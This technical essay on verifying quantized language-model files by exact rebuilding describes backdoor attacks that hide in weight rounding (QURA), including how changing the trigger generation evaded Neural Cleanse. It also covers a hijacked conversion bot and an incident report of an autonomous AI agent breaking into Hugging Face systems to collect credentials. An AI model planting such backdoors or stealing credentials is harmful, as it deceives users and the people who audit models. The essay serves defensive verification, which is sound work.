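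In all the image tests at 4 bits, QURA had a success rate of at least 78% and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.87 percentage points compared with ordinary quantization. Several of the backdoored copies were more accurate than the ordinarily quantized ones, so a user who checked only accuracy might have preferred them. They were probably more accurate because QURA also tunes the harmless part of its rounding.

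At 8 bits the steps are much finer, which limits the attacker more. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on ResNet-18 only 35% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set, the attack succeeded 95% of the time, but accuracy fell from 53% to 20%. ViT was an exception, with success rates above 98% and hardly any loss of accuracy on all three image sets.

Backdoor detection tools did not reliably find this backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each possible label, flagged seven of the nine backdoored image models. After Chen and colleagues changed how QURA generates its trigger, in two different ways, Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the attacker's label in any of the models.

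They suggest that a defender who has kept the original model could measure how far each weight moved and look for suspicious patterns. This should work well against plain nearest rounding, because honest rounding moves a weight by at most half a step unless the weight lies outside the range of the codes. But some honest quantizers also round weights to a code other than the nearest, because this can bring the layer's output closer to the original. With an exact rebuild, the defender doesn't have to judge why a weight moved, since any departure from the honest codes changes the hash.

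These experiments show that the threat is real for classifiers much smaller than today's chat models. They don't show that QURA would work on a GGUF file, whose quantizer shares step sizes among blocks of weights, or that it could plant something as complex as a hidden change in a chatbot's behavior. A rebuild would be useful in either case, because it doesn't require knowing the attacker's goal.

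### Corrupt quantizers and conversion services

Chen and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker: a conversion service that manipulates the rounding, and someone who slips malicious code into an open-source quantizer. The kind of rebuild that can expose this code depends on where the code is.

| Location of the malicious code | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The publisher's private copy of the quantizer | a rebuild with any clean copy |
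| The ready-made executable that other people download | a rebuild with a quantizer compiled from source |
| The compiler that built the quantizer | a rebuild with a quantizer compiled by an unrelated compiler |
| The quantizer's public source | a review of the source; the rebuild will match |

DDC's extra compilation matters if the verifier's quantizer might carry the same corruption as the publisher's, but not if the publisher simply edited the file. A compiler could recognise the rounding routine in llama.cpp and translate it into something like QURA, much as Thompson's compiler recognised `login`. To make this survive a recompilation of the compiler, the attacker would need Thompson's full self-reproducing trick, which would be in the compiler and not in any model.

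Attackers have already corrupted the published packages of established AI tools. PyPI (2026), which runs the main public collection of Python software, reported malware in LiteLLM, a tool for calling language models, and in another package, telnyx. The malware ran on installation and stole credentials. *TeamPCP strikes again* (Satou, 2026) reported that three successive versions of xinference, a program for running models, were compromised in the same way. Neither LiteLLM nor xinference is a quantizer, and neither report describes altered weights. But anyone who rebuilt a model using a similarly corrupted package, even a fresh copy from the official source, could reproduce the attacker's changes and report that the models match.

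The closest case to a compromised conversion service is a demonstration involving a Hugging Face tool. The tool converted models from a PyTorch format, which can contain executable code, into Safetensors, a format designed to exclude it. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), anyone could request a conversion of any public model. The service then sent the model's owner a proposed change containing the converted file, which they could accept or ignore.

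HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* shows how an attacker could have used the conversion service against its users. To convert a PyTorch model, the service had to load it, and loading it ran any code inside. The security company submitted a specially prepared model and got its code to run on the service. An attacker who did the same could have taken the official conversion bot's credentials and used them to propose altered models to any owner on the site. In a separate test on an imitation of the service, the researchers replaced one of its functions, and the replacement stayed in place for later visitors. The same method could have altered every model that others converted afterward.

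The service compared the sizes of the original and converted files and refused to continue if they differed by more than 1%, but the researchers' code ran first and disabled this check. Even a perfect comparison would have failed in the same way, because it would have run on the machine that the attacker controlled. Wheeler's requirement of a trustworthy comparison applies here as it does to compilers, so somebody has to compare the files on a different machine.

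In March 2023, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* listed the conversion program as vulnerable to this kind of code execution. By the time HiddenLayer published its findings in February 2024, the bot had made 42,657 contributions. Among the most-downloaded models from Google and Microsoft, those that had accepted its changes were downloaded more than 16 million times in a single month. HiddenLayer says it did not take the credentials or alter anyone's model. It raised the possibility that someone else had, but reported no evidence of it.

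Converting weights between formats without rounding is easier to verify than quantization, because every weight should be unchanged and a verifier can compare them one by one. Yet owners accepted the bot's files largely because they trusted the bot.

Later break-ins at Hugging Face also reached systems close to the models. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reports suspected access to secrets on the kind of hosted workspace where the conversion tool ran. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that entered through a malicious dataset and collected credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

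None of these reports describes a service that altered the weights it converted. The malicious GGUF files found so far hid their payloads outside the weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned almost 3.3 million public repositories and found five such models, with payloads in the chat template or after the end of the weight data. This is only weak evidence that rounding attacks are rare, because a rounding backdoor needs neither hiding place and looks like ordinary weights.

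### Where diversity helps

Checking one quantizer against another from a different project generally won't work, because quantizers with different designs can produce different outputs even if neither has been tampered with. In the four-weight example with the importance matrix, a quantizer that calculates the step from the largest weight writes -6 as the last code, while one that searches for the lowest weighted error could write -7. A majority vote among several quantizers wouldn't help either, because there is no single correct output.

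An independent program could check the original if its author copied the original's arithmetic exactly, operation by operation. This might expose an accidental bug in the original, but it is a lot of work and isn't needed for Wheeler's argument. He keeps the parent's source fixed and changes the compiler that builds it. For quantization, the verifier should likewise keep the quantizer's source and version fixed and vary its environment.

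Using a different compiler protects against a corrupt one. Using a different machine, preferably with another operating system and processor, protects against a system that alters programs or files without the user's knowledge. Liu and Tsai's experiments suggest that both are practical. They built the same version of llama.cpp with the GCC compiler on a Linux PC and with the Clang compiler on an Apple computer. Once they had fixed one setting for floating-point arithmetic, the two quantizers wrote identical files in all four formats they tested.

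That setting shows a drawback of diversity. As the verifier's environment differs more from the publisher's, a match becomes more convincing, but an honest file also becomes more likely to fail to match. DDC has the same difficulty, but compilers mostly handle text and whole numbers, while much of a quantizer's arithmetic involves fractions, which computers round in slightly different ways.

It therefore makes sense for the verifier to start with the publisher's stated environment, if there is one, and change the compiler or machine afterwards. The first run corresponds to Wheeler's regeneration check. If it matches and a later run doesn't, the verifier knows that the inputs are right and that the mismatch comes from whatever changed between the runs, which could be a benign difference in arithmetic or a corrupt tool.

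Using different operators protects against a dishonest or hacked verifier. Liu and Tsai assume that at least one rebuilder performs the conversion faithfully. If an honest conversion can produce only one output, that rebuilder will detect any deviation, and additional rebuilders only add robustness. But users may not know which rebuilder is honest. If nine report a match and one reports a mismatch, a majority vote doesn't show who is right, but anyone with the inputs can rerun the conversion.

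Someone who has rebuilt the model has a clean copy and could use it instead of the published one. But if everyone else downloaded the verifier's copy, they would still be trusting a single party, just as users who switch to a trusted compiler still depend on a single compiler. Comparing the two files is safer because an attacker would have to corrupt both parties' work in the same way, and the publisher must release Q before knowing who will check it.

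### What a match proves

A verifier often won't know the publisher's environment. Liu and Tsai point out that the verifier can try plausible environments one after another and accept a match with any of them. The repeated attempts do very little harm here, although repeating a statistical test until it succeeds would make the result almost worthless. With a 256-bit hash, an unrelated file has about one chance in 2^256 of matching, and a thousand attempts raise that only to about one in 2^246.

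The more serious worry is that if twenty ordinary environments produce twenty different honest files, a dishonest publisher could pick whichever suits them best. But those files differ by accident, whereas QURA had to coordinate the rounding of many weights to plant its trigger. There is no reason to expect any of the twenty files to have that coordination by chance.

A match found by searching a list of environments is thus nearly as good as one from a recorded environment, as long as every environment on the list is trustworthy. The list can include different compilers, settings and official versions of the quantizer, but not a modified quantizer from the publisher, since that would reproduce the publisher's file.

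The recipe and the importance matrix need more care because they give an attacker far more freedom. For the models that Liu and Tsai rebuilt, a recipe has at most a few hundred labels, so a person can read them and ask why, say, one group of tensors has an unusual format. An importance matrix is a long list of numbers with no obvious right values, and in the four-weight example, halving one of them changed a code. Rebuilding with the publisher's matrix cannot show that the matrix was benign, and Liu and Tsai do not test how much harm an attacker could do through the matrix alone.

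If the conversion used no matrix, or used one supplied by a party unconnected with the publisher, a match is strong evidence that nobody planted anything during quantization. If the publisher chose the matrix, a match still rules out edits to the finished file and corrupt rounding code, but the publisher could still have used the matrix to steer the quantization. In either case, a match does not rule out a backdoor already in W.

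Even if the whole file doesn't match, a verifier can hash each tensor separately, clear the ones that match, and concentrate on the rest, although an attacker may need to alter only a few tensors.

### What a mismatch proves

A mismatch is much less informative, as it is in DDC. The publisher may have tampered with the file, or the verifier may have the wrong version, recipe, matrix or compiler setting. According to Liu and Tsai, a mismatch implies tampering only if the other inputs are right and every environment the rebuilders use gives the same honest output.

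Suppose, for illustration, that publishers have tampered with one file in 1,000, that a tampered file never matches, and that half of all honest files also fail to match because of some unrecorded detail. Out of 1,000 files, about 500 will fail to match, and only one of those will have been tampered with. A mismatch therefore raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to about 0.2%, which is too low to justify an accusation. If only one honest file in 10,000 failed to match, a mismatch would raise the probability to about 91%.

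In both cases, a match shows that the file is clean, regardless of how often honest conversions fail to match, because a tampered file never matches. A verifier can therefore clear a model today, even with poor records and a lot of guesswork, but can accuse a publisher only after finding out how often and why honest conversions fail to match.

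## Why can two honest conversions of the same weights differ?

An honest quantizer can turn the same weights into different files because computers round the results of arithmetic. Most of these rounding errors vanish when the quantizer reduces each weight to a few bits, but some change a stored step size or code. In llama.cpp's main formats, such a change stays within a few hundred weights, but with some other methods it can affect most of the model.

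### How llama.cpp chooses its steps

Most popular GGUF files use a family of formats called k-quants. Q4_K, which holds most of the weights in a Q4_K_M file, divides each tensor into superblocks of 256 weights and each superblock into eight blocks of 32. The four-weight example used a single step and codes from -8 to 7. Q4_K uses codes from 0 to 15 and gives each block an offset as well as a step, so that the codes fit the range of weights in that block. To restore a weight, software calculates:

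weight ≈ (d × s × c) − (e × m)

Here c is the weight's 4-bit code, s and m are 6-bit numbers for the block's step and offset, and d and e are 16-bit numbers that all eight blocks share. A superblock therefore needs 1,024 bits for codes, 96 for steps and offsets, and 32 for the shared numbers, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q5_K has the same layout with 5-bit codes. Q6_K has sixteen blocks of 16 weights and no offset.

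The quantizer finds the step and offset for each Q4_K block by trial and error:

1. It makes a first guess from the smallest and largest weights in the block.
2. It tries about twenty slightly different steps, rounding all 32 weights to codes each time.
3. For each set of codes, it calculates the step and offset that fit the original weights best.
4. It adds up the squared errors, giving some weights more importance than others, and keeps the candidate with the lowest total.
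5. After finishing all eight blocks, it reduces their steps and offsets to 6 bits and rounds the weights once more, using the reduced values.

Fitting the step and adding up the errors both consist mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and summing the products. Different compilers can turn this arithmetic into instructions that give slightly different answers.

### When a product is rounded

Suppose a calculator that rounds to three significant digits computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. The answer is 0 if the calculator rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, but 0.0001 if it rounds only after subtracting.

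The same thing happens in a processor, with about seven digits instead of three. Many processors have a "fused multiply-add" instruction, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds only at the end. Compilers may replace a separate multiplication and addition with this instruction, which is called contraction. Contraction is faster and usually a little more accurate, and the C standard allows it. The last digits of a result can therefore depend on the compiler, its settings and the type of processor, even if the source code is the same.

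An error in the seventh digit can matter because the quantizer uses the result to choose between steps rather than just storing it. In the four-weight example, the step 0.31/7 gave a total squared error of about 0.000714. The total for a step of 0.04 is 0.0001 plus 0.0009 times the importance of the first weight. If that importance is 0.6825397 and the other three weights each have an importance of 1, the two totals agree to seven digits. The processor's rounding then determines which total comes out lower. One computer may keep 0.31/7 and write the codes 7, -3, 2 and -6, while another chooses 0.04 and writes 7, -3, 2 and -7. The first weight becomes 0.31 in one file and 0.28 in the other, though neither file is a worse conversion by the quantizer's own measure.

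Such close calls are rare in any one block. But a model with 1.1 billion weights in Q4_K has more than 30 million blocks, each with about twenty candidate steps, so some close calls are almost certain.

Even if both computers choose the same candidate, their steps may differ in the last digit. The difference usually disappears when the quantizer reduces the step to 6 bits, unless the step lies on the boundary between two 6-bit values. A change to the largest step in a superblock can also alter d, which affects all 256 weights. The change cannot spread further because the quantizer converts each superblock separately.

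### The same weights on two computers

Liu and Tsai quantized the same 16-bit GGUF file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, without an importance matrix. On each machine they built llama.cpp twice, once with the default settings and once with contraction switched off.

With four formats, this made 16 configurations. They ran each one ten times and got ten identical files in every case, so the quantizer does nothing random. Any differences had to come from the build or the machine.

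| Format | Searches for the best step | Default builds agree | Builds without contraction agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | yes | no | yes |
| Q5_K_M | yes | no | yes |
| IQ4_XS | yes | no | yes |
| Q8_0 | no | yes | yes |

IQ4_XS is a related 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values. Q8_0 calculates each block's step directly from the block's largest weight, so it doesn't have to choose between nearly tied candidate steps.

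The default builds disagreed because only one of them used contraction. This release compiles the quantization code for the most basic kind of 64-bit PC processor, which has no fused instruction. Apple's processors all have one, and Clang, the compiler on the Apple computer, uses it by default. The PC's default output therefore matched that of both builds without contraction.

The location of the differences fits this explanation. The metadata was identical in both files, and the block steps and offsets had the highest rate of changed bytes. The codes changed at a lower rate but accounted for 73% of the changed bytes, because they take up most of the file. Liu and Tsai found the same kind of divergence in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters when they compared default and contraction-free builds on the Apple computer.

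They also checked whether switching off contraction makes the model worse. They measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text (lower is better). It was 10.744 for the default Apple build and 10.750 without contraction, an increase of 0.06%. The standard error was nearly as large as the difference, so the true increase could well be zero. They tested only one model in one format, but there is no obvious reason to expect a larger effect in other models or formats. Contraction makes each calculation slightly more precise, by far less than the gap between two 4-bit codes.

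### The proposed fix

A developer with the username theadamdanielsson found the cause before Liu and Tsai did. In July 2026 the developer submitted pull request 25353 to llama.cpp, a proposed change that switches off contraction for the source file containing the quantization code. Liu and Tsai reproduced the result independently and credit the pull request for both the diagnosis and the fix.

The same developer's ggufpacker already uses the fix. It packages the inputs to a conversion, and its published tests check whether different machines can recreate the quantized file exactly from them. According to Liu and Tsai, the project reports exact matches for files made with the fix. For files made earlier, it could recreate Q8_0 exactly, but most k-quants needed a separate set of corrections. This pattern is expected if the search for a step causes the differences.

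The pull request was still open in September 2026, and it is unclear whether the maintainers accepted it before ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026) announced a new major version on 13 November. Anyone rebuilding a model with that version should check how its quantization code is compiled, or switch off contraction.

Diverse double-compiling requires the parent, here the quantizer's source, to be portable and deterministic for the given input. The source is deterministic, as the ten identical runs show, but it isn't portable for k-quants. Switching off contraction stops the compiler from choosing when to round, which was enough to restore portability on the two platforms tested.

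The setting also worked on an older release of llama.cpp, with and without an importance matrix. A checker still needs to know which release the publisher used, because developers keep trying to improve the search itself. For example, compilade's *ggml-quants : weighted rounding algorithms with cumulative search* proposes new rounding methods for several formats. A better search would produce different codes from the same weights, even if everyone controlled the arithmetic carefully.

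Not all GGUF files come from llama.cpp's quantizer. Brevitas, a separate quantization library, can write GGUF files in Q8_0, Q4_0, Q4_1 and Q4_K. A verifier who checked a Brevitas file by running llama.cpp on the same weights would be repeating the wrong procedure.

Some tools also calculate the recipe instead of taking it from a preset. *LookAtMyQuant* (2026) describes one that compresses each part of a model in turn, measures how far the output moves from the original, and chooses the combination of formats that does the least total damage at a given file size. In the author's test on Gemma 4 E2B, the resulting file stayed much closer to the original than a Q4_K_M file of the same size. The author did not publish that file, so users have to make it themselves, and two users could end up with different recipes if two formats did almost equal damage. But a finished GGUF file lists the format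 of every tensor, so a verifier can copy the recipe from the file without repeating the measurements.

### Blocks that contain only zeros

Liu and Tsai also found a difference unrelated to contraction. In the Q8_0 versions of two small Qwen3.5 models, a single tensor differed between the Apple computer and the PC. That tensor contained blocks in which every weight was zero.

When every weight in a block is zero, the step is also zero, so dividing the weights by the step means calculating 0/0, which is undefined. llama.cpp's implementations for the two processors turned this result into different codes. Software restores each weight by multiplying its code by the step, so every code in the block gives a weight of zero, and the two models have identical weights but different hashes.

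A verifier who knows the publisher's processor type can avoid this problem by using the same type. Having the quantizer write a fixed code for every block that contains only zeros would be a more lasting solution.

### Recomputing an importance matrix

In the tests so far, the importance matrix is a finished input. Recomputing it is much harder than repeating the quantization, because that requires running the model over a whole calibration text.

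Running a model mostly means adding up long lists of products, and the order of addition can change the result. A calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, so adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Software splits long sums differently on different processors to use the hardware efficiently. Each layer then takes the previous layer's slightly different results as its input.

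Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the published importance matrix for Qwen3.5-0.8B on an Apple computer and a PC. They had the 16-bit model, the stated release of llama.cpp and a copy of the calibration text with the correct hash. Their results had the same 186 entries and token counts as the published matrix, but none of the entries contained exactly the same importance values. The values typically differed from the published ones by about 1 part in 18,000 on both computers, and the two computers' results also differed from each other.

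This tiny discrepancy was enough to change the model. Liu and Tsai had reproduced the published file exactly using the publisher's matrix. When they quantized the weights again with the same settings but their own matrix, 141 of the 335 tensors came out different.

Switching off contraction did not help, and on the Apple computer it left the matrix unchanged. One possible reason is that the compiler setting only stops the compiler from adding fused instructions itself. According to llama.cpp's change log, a developer deliberately added fused multiply-add to the program that computes the matrix, and the setting would not remove an instruction written explicitly in the source. Liu and Tsai suspect that the publisher did the calculation in some way they had not tried. The publisher may well have used a graphics processor (GPU), since people often run the model on one at this stage. llama.cpp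 always runs the later quantization on the ordinary processor.

The practical answer is to publish the importance matrix, which lets a verifier repeat the quantization without the calibration text. The matrix needs only one number for each input to a tensor, so it is small compared with the model, and a signed hash can identify the exact copy. Some publishers already publish theirs, including Unsloth, which produces many popular quantized models and offers the matrix for its version of Qwen3.8-27B. Checking that the matrix came from the calibration text remains the harder problem.

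### GPTQ

For GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues introduced in 2022, the data from the calibration text is much larger and affects the weights more directly. GPTQ tries to preserve the output of each layer, even if that means moving individual weights further from their original values. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The software selects calibration samples, often 128 passages from a large collection of text, and runs them through the model up to the layer it is about to quantize.
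2. For each weight matrix, it calculates a table H that shows how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. Each entry is a sum of products over all the samples.
3. It adds a small amount to the diagonal of H, for stability, and calculates the inverse of the table.
4. It rounds the first column of weights, then uses the inverse to adjust all the remaining columns so that they cancel as much of the rounding error as possible. It repeats this for each column in turn.
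5. It runs the samples through the newly quantized layer and uses the results as the inputs to the next one.

Ordinary rounding turns weights of 1.4 and 2.3, measured in quantization steps, into 1 and 2. If both weights always receive the same input, only their sum affects the output, and rounding has lowered that sum from 3.7 to 3. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 1, but it adds the lost 0.4 to the second weight before rounding it. That makes 2.7, which rounds to 3, so the sum is 4, closer to the original 3.7.

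Usually the two inputs are only partly alike, so GPTQ passes on part of the error. If the calibration samples give a fraction of 0.499, the second weight becomes 2.4996 and rounds to 2. If they give 0.501, it becomes 2.5004 and rounds to 3. The rounded weight is almost half a step too low in the first case and almost half a step too high in the second, so GPTQ adjusts the third weight in opposite directions. The disagreement can continue across the whole row. It also changes the layer's output, and therefore the table H for every later layer.

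A k-quant quantizer processes each superblock independently, so a difference in one doesn't affect the others. In GPTQ, differences can spread, which is the main reason to expect it to be harder to reproduce on different hardware.

The calibration samples affect the result through H. If the software picks them at random, a verifier needs either a copy of the selected samples or the random seed, the exact version of the text collection and the selection code. The core of the method uses no other random numbers. The order of GPU arithmetic also matters when the software runs the model, adds up H and inverts H. A common option processes the most important columns first, and if two columns are almost equally important, a rounding difference can reverse their order.

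Publishing the intermediate data works well for an importance matrix but would be clumsy for GPTQ, because its table H has a row and a column for every input to a layer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the tables for all the layers would take up about 16 GB in 32-bit numbers, even without duplicate entries, which is about as large as the full-precision model. The publisher would also have to specify how to invert the tables, since different software might round that calculation differently.

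### AWQ

AWQ, introduced by Lin and colleagues in 2023, relies on the observation that a small share of the weights matters much more than the rest, and that these weights tend to receive the largest inputs. It protects these weights by making them larger before rounding. It does not pass errors from one weight to another.

In the four-weight example with a step of 0.31/7, the third weight, 0.07, became 0.089. Suppose the software first doubles it to 0.14 and halves the corresponding input, which leaves the layer's output unchanged. The doubled weight is 3.16 steps and rounds to 3, or 0.133. With the halved input, this has the same effect as a weight of 0.066, so the error falls from 0.019 to 0.004.

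The procedure for a whole layer is:

1. Run calibration samples through the model and record the average size of each input.
2. Choose how strongly to enlarge the weights that receive large inputs, from not at all to in full proportion to the input. The software tries about twenty settings.
3. For each setting, quantize the enlarged weights and compare the layer's output on the samples with the original output.
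4. Keep the setting with the smallest error, then run a similar search for the best point at which to cut off extreme weights.
5. Round the resulting weights to the nearest codes.

As with GPTQ, the verifier must know exactly which samples the publisher used, and the random seed if the software shuffled them. GPU arithmetic can affect the average input sizes and the comparison of errors. If two settings give nearly the same error, a rounding difference can change the scaling of a whole layer, and so a large share of its codes.

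These ties should be uncommon, because AWQ makes far fewer such choices than a k-quant has blocks. Small differences in the average input sizes probably cause problems more often. They slightly change the scaling factors, and a few of the billions of weights will lie close enough to a rounding boundary to get a different code. A publisher could help by releasing the scaling factors and cut-off points, which take up little space. A verifier could then skip the searches and repeat only the final rounding, but this would leave the publisher free to choose the factors, much as with an importance matrix.

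### How repeatable are GPU calculations?

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a model's answers can vary because the software may split up the calculation differently when it processes a different number of requests together. The common assumption that GPUs give unpredictable results because they do many calculations at once is too simple. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU gives the same result every time, down to the last bit.

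Changing the hardware makes agreement less likely. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, report that the same model, prompt and software can produce different text on different GPUs, even if the model always picks its most likely next word. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, report that the number of GPUs and the number of requests in a batch can also change the output. They found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

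These studies are about running models, not quantizing them. But GPTQ and AWQ both run the model on calibration samples, so the same differences should affect their calculations. The studies give some reason to expect a repeat conversion to match on the same type of GPU, with the same software and batch size, and much less reason to expect a match on different hardware. Liu and Tsai did not test GPTQ or AWQ, but they suggest that GPU-based quantization may have to rely on attestation, a signed statement by secure hardware that a given program ran on given inputs.

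That may be too pessimistic, because programmers can fix the order of GPU arithmetic if they design their software to do so. wwoosshh's *GeulPU* (2026) describes a program that runs GGUF models and produces bit-identical raw outputs across batch sizes and GPU manufacturers. It does not quantize models, but running the calibration samples in such a program would remove a main source of disagreement. The software would still have to fix the arithmetic for H and its inverse, or for AWQ's searches.

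### Learned rounding

Some methods go further and train the rounding itself. Intel's AutoRound, a well-known example, uses a method that Cheng and colleagues published in 2023. It gives each weight its own adjustable number, between minus half and plus half a step, which it adds before rounding. A value near zero leaves ordinary rounding in place, while one further from zero can move the weight to the next code up or down.

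The software sets these numbers by training on one part of the model at a time. It runs a small random batch of calibration samples through the quantized part and compares the output with that of the original part. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number would reduce the error, and changes the number by a small, fixed amount in that direction. It repeats this a few hundred times and keeps the best result. The limits of each block's range are adjustable too.

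Using only the slope's direction makes the method sensitive to tiny errors. If the calculated slope is 0.000000001 on one GPU and -0.000000001 on another, the GPUs move the number in opposite directions, each as far as it would for a large slope. Later batches may correct the difference, or it may grow as the surrounding weights adapt to it. A verifier also has to reproduce the selection of calibration samples and the random choice of batches at every stage.

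Learned rounding also makes tampering harder to recognise from the weights alone, because both it and the QURA attack move some weights away from their nearest codes. An exact rebuild would show whether the weights had been tampered with, but learned rounding is one of the hardest methods to reproduce exactly. A publisher could release the final rounding choices, but these are effectively the quantized weights, so a verifier who started from them would not be checking anything.

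### Quantization-aware training

Quantization-aware training produces the low-bit model through further training, which makes it harder to decide what to rebuild the model from. The developer keeps a high-precision copy of the weights during training. At each step, the software rounds them to the low-bit format, runs the rounded model on some training data, and measures the error. It then updates the high-precision copy, usually ignoring the rounding when it calculates which way each weight should move. Over thousands of steps, the model learns to work well despite the rounding. At the end, the developer rounds the weights one last time and releases the result.

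This process involves up to three models: the original full-precision release, the high-precision weights at the end of the extra training, and the quantized model. Reproducing the trained weights from the original requires repeating the training run with the same data in the same order, the same random seeds and the same arithmetic, possibly across many GPUs. Outsiders rarely have even the data. The final rounding is an ordinary conversion and may be very easy to repeat if the developer publishes the trained high-precision weights.

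In April 2025, Google released 4-bit versions of its Gemma 3 models made with quantization-aware training, along with the unquantized weights from the end of that training. A verifier can therefore check the conversion from those weights to 4 bits. Even if the check succeeds, an audit of the original Gemma 3 release does not cover the 4-bit versions, because the extra training changed the weights before they were rounded. Auditors would have to examine the new unquantized weights separately.

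Other developers have released only the low-bit version. In August 2025 OpenAI published its gpt-oss models with most of their weights in MXFP4, a format in which 32 four-bit numbers share a scale. OpenAI had used this format during the later stages of training. In November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking with most of its weights in a 4-bit format, also after quantization-aware training. For these models, an outsider has no W from which to rebuild Q.

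Auditors can still examine such a model, because the low-bit file is the developer's official release, which they can test directly and the developer can sign. People then run the same weights that were audited, unless someone converts them again. llama.cpp supports gpt-oss in its native MXFP4 format, so a conversion to GGUF can keep the 4-bit values and only rearrange them. A verifier can check this by comparing the values one by one. If someone converts the weights to a different number format, the official low-bit release takes the place of W, and the verifier has to repeat the new conversion from that release.

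## Can outsiders rebuild the quantized models people download today?

To repeat a conversion exactly, an outsider needs the publisher's inputs and either a record of the build environment or a good guess at it. Liu and Tsai checked how often the publishers of popular GGUF files provide all of this, then tried to rebuild a handful of the files.

### A census of 198 repositories

In August 2026, the researchers selected the 200 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face with the most downloads over the previous 30 days. They sampled by popularity to study the files people actually run. Two repositories contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. They picked one file from each, preferably the Q4_K_M version.

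They didn't have to download whole models. Anything a publisher records about a conversion should be in the file's header, which takes up the first few megabytes, or on the model card, the page of documentation that goes with the repository. For each file they asked four questions:

1. Can an outsider get the full-precision weights?
2. Is there a record of the quantizer and its version?
3. If the publisher used an importance matrix, can an outsider get it?
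4. Is there a record of anything else about the build environment, such as the compiler or processor type?

None of the 198 files met all four criteria for being verifiable. The result was the same for the 165 repositories that hold text or multimodal language models rather than speech or image models.

An outsider could get both the weights and the importance matrix for 148 of the 198 repositories (75%), if the weights count as available whenever the publisher names a base model with public full-precision weights. But if the publisher quantized a fine-tuned model, the named base may be the model before fine-tuning, which has different weights. If the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file, the count falls to 111 (56%). Both counts may still be a little high, because they treat a file with no trace of an importance matrix as one made without it, and llama.cpp has an option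 that removes the trace.

All 198 files failed the version and environment checks, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the quantizer's release, the compiler, the processor type or the compiler settings. Its `general.quantization_version` field holds the revision of the storage format, not the quantizer's release. No header could have passed this part of the checklist, even if the publisher had been willing to disclose everything.

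Liu and Tsai also checked whether publishers had put the information on their model cards. They gave 12 AI agents one card each and told them to disprove the label "not verifiable", but none succeeded. They also searched all 198 cards for release numbers and code identifiers and checked every hit by hand. Publishers named the llama.cpp release on 19 cards, 18 of which used the standard templates of two publishers. No card listed the compiler, the processor type or the setting for floating-point contraction. Sixty cards mentioned platforms such as Apple's chips, but only for running the model.

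The missing record matters more for some files than for others. Of the files, 154 use formats whose quantizer searches for the best step, so a different compiler could easily produce different bytes. The other 44 include Q8_0 files, which usually come out the same on different machines, and some files that were not quantized.

### Trying environments instead of reading a record

The zero measures what publishers disclose, not the result of attempts to rebuild all 198 files. Liu and Tsai showed that a verifier can rebuild at least three of the files by trying likely environments. That minimum is low because they tried only four.

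The four models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Qwen3.5, came from repositories by one Hugging Face publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. For each model, bartowski provides a full-precision GGUF file and the importance matrix, and names the llama.cpp release on the model card. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 versions of each model, eight files in total, on an x86 Linux PC and an arm64 Apple computer.

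They compared the files by hashing each tensor. Hashes of the whole files would have differed even if the weights were identical, because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's path on the publisher's disk into the metadata. A match in this trial therefore covers only the weights, not the chat template or anything else in the file.

The table shows how many tensors matched. "Card alone" means the rebuild used the named release, the published matrix and the standard preset. The last column shows the results with contraction switched off.

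| Model and format | Tensors | x86, card alone | x86, with recipe | arm64, with recipe, no contraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
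| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

With the model card alone, no Q4_K_M file matched on either machine, and only one of the eight files matched at all. The main reason was that Bartowski had labelled the Qwen3.5 files "Q4_K_M" but had not used llama.cpp's standard mixture of formats. In each model, between 75 and 100 tensors differed from the preset. Some were still in 32 bits, and others were in 5-, 6- or 8-bit formats where the preset would have used fewer bits. The card doesn't mention this, so Liu and Tsai copied the mixture from the header of the published file.

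On the PC, this was enough to match seven of the eight files. On the Apple computer, they also had to switch off contraction. With the right recipe but the default build, only 193 of the 335 tensors in the smallest Q4_K_M file matched. With contraction off, five of the eight files matched completely. Two of the other three each had one tensor that didn't match, because the two processors store different codes for blocks that contain only zeros.

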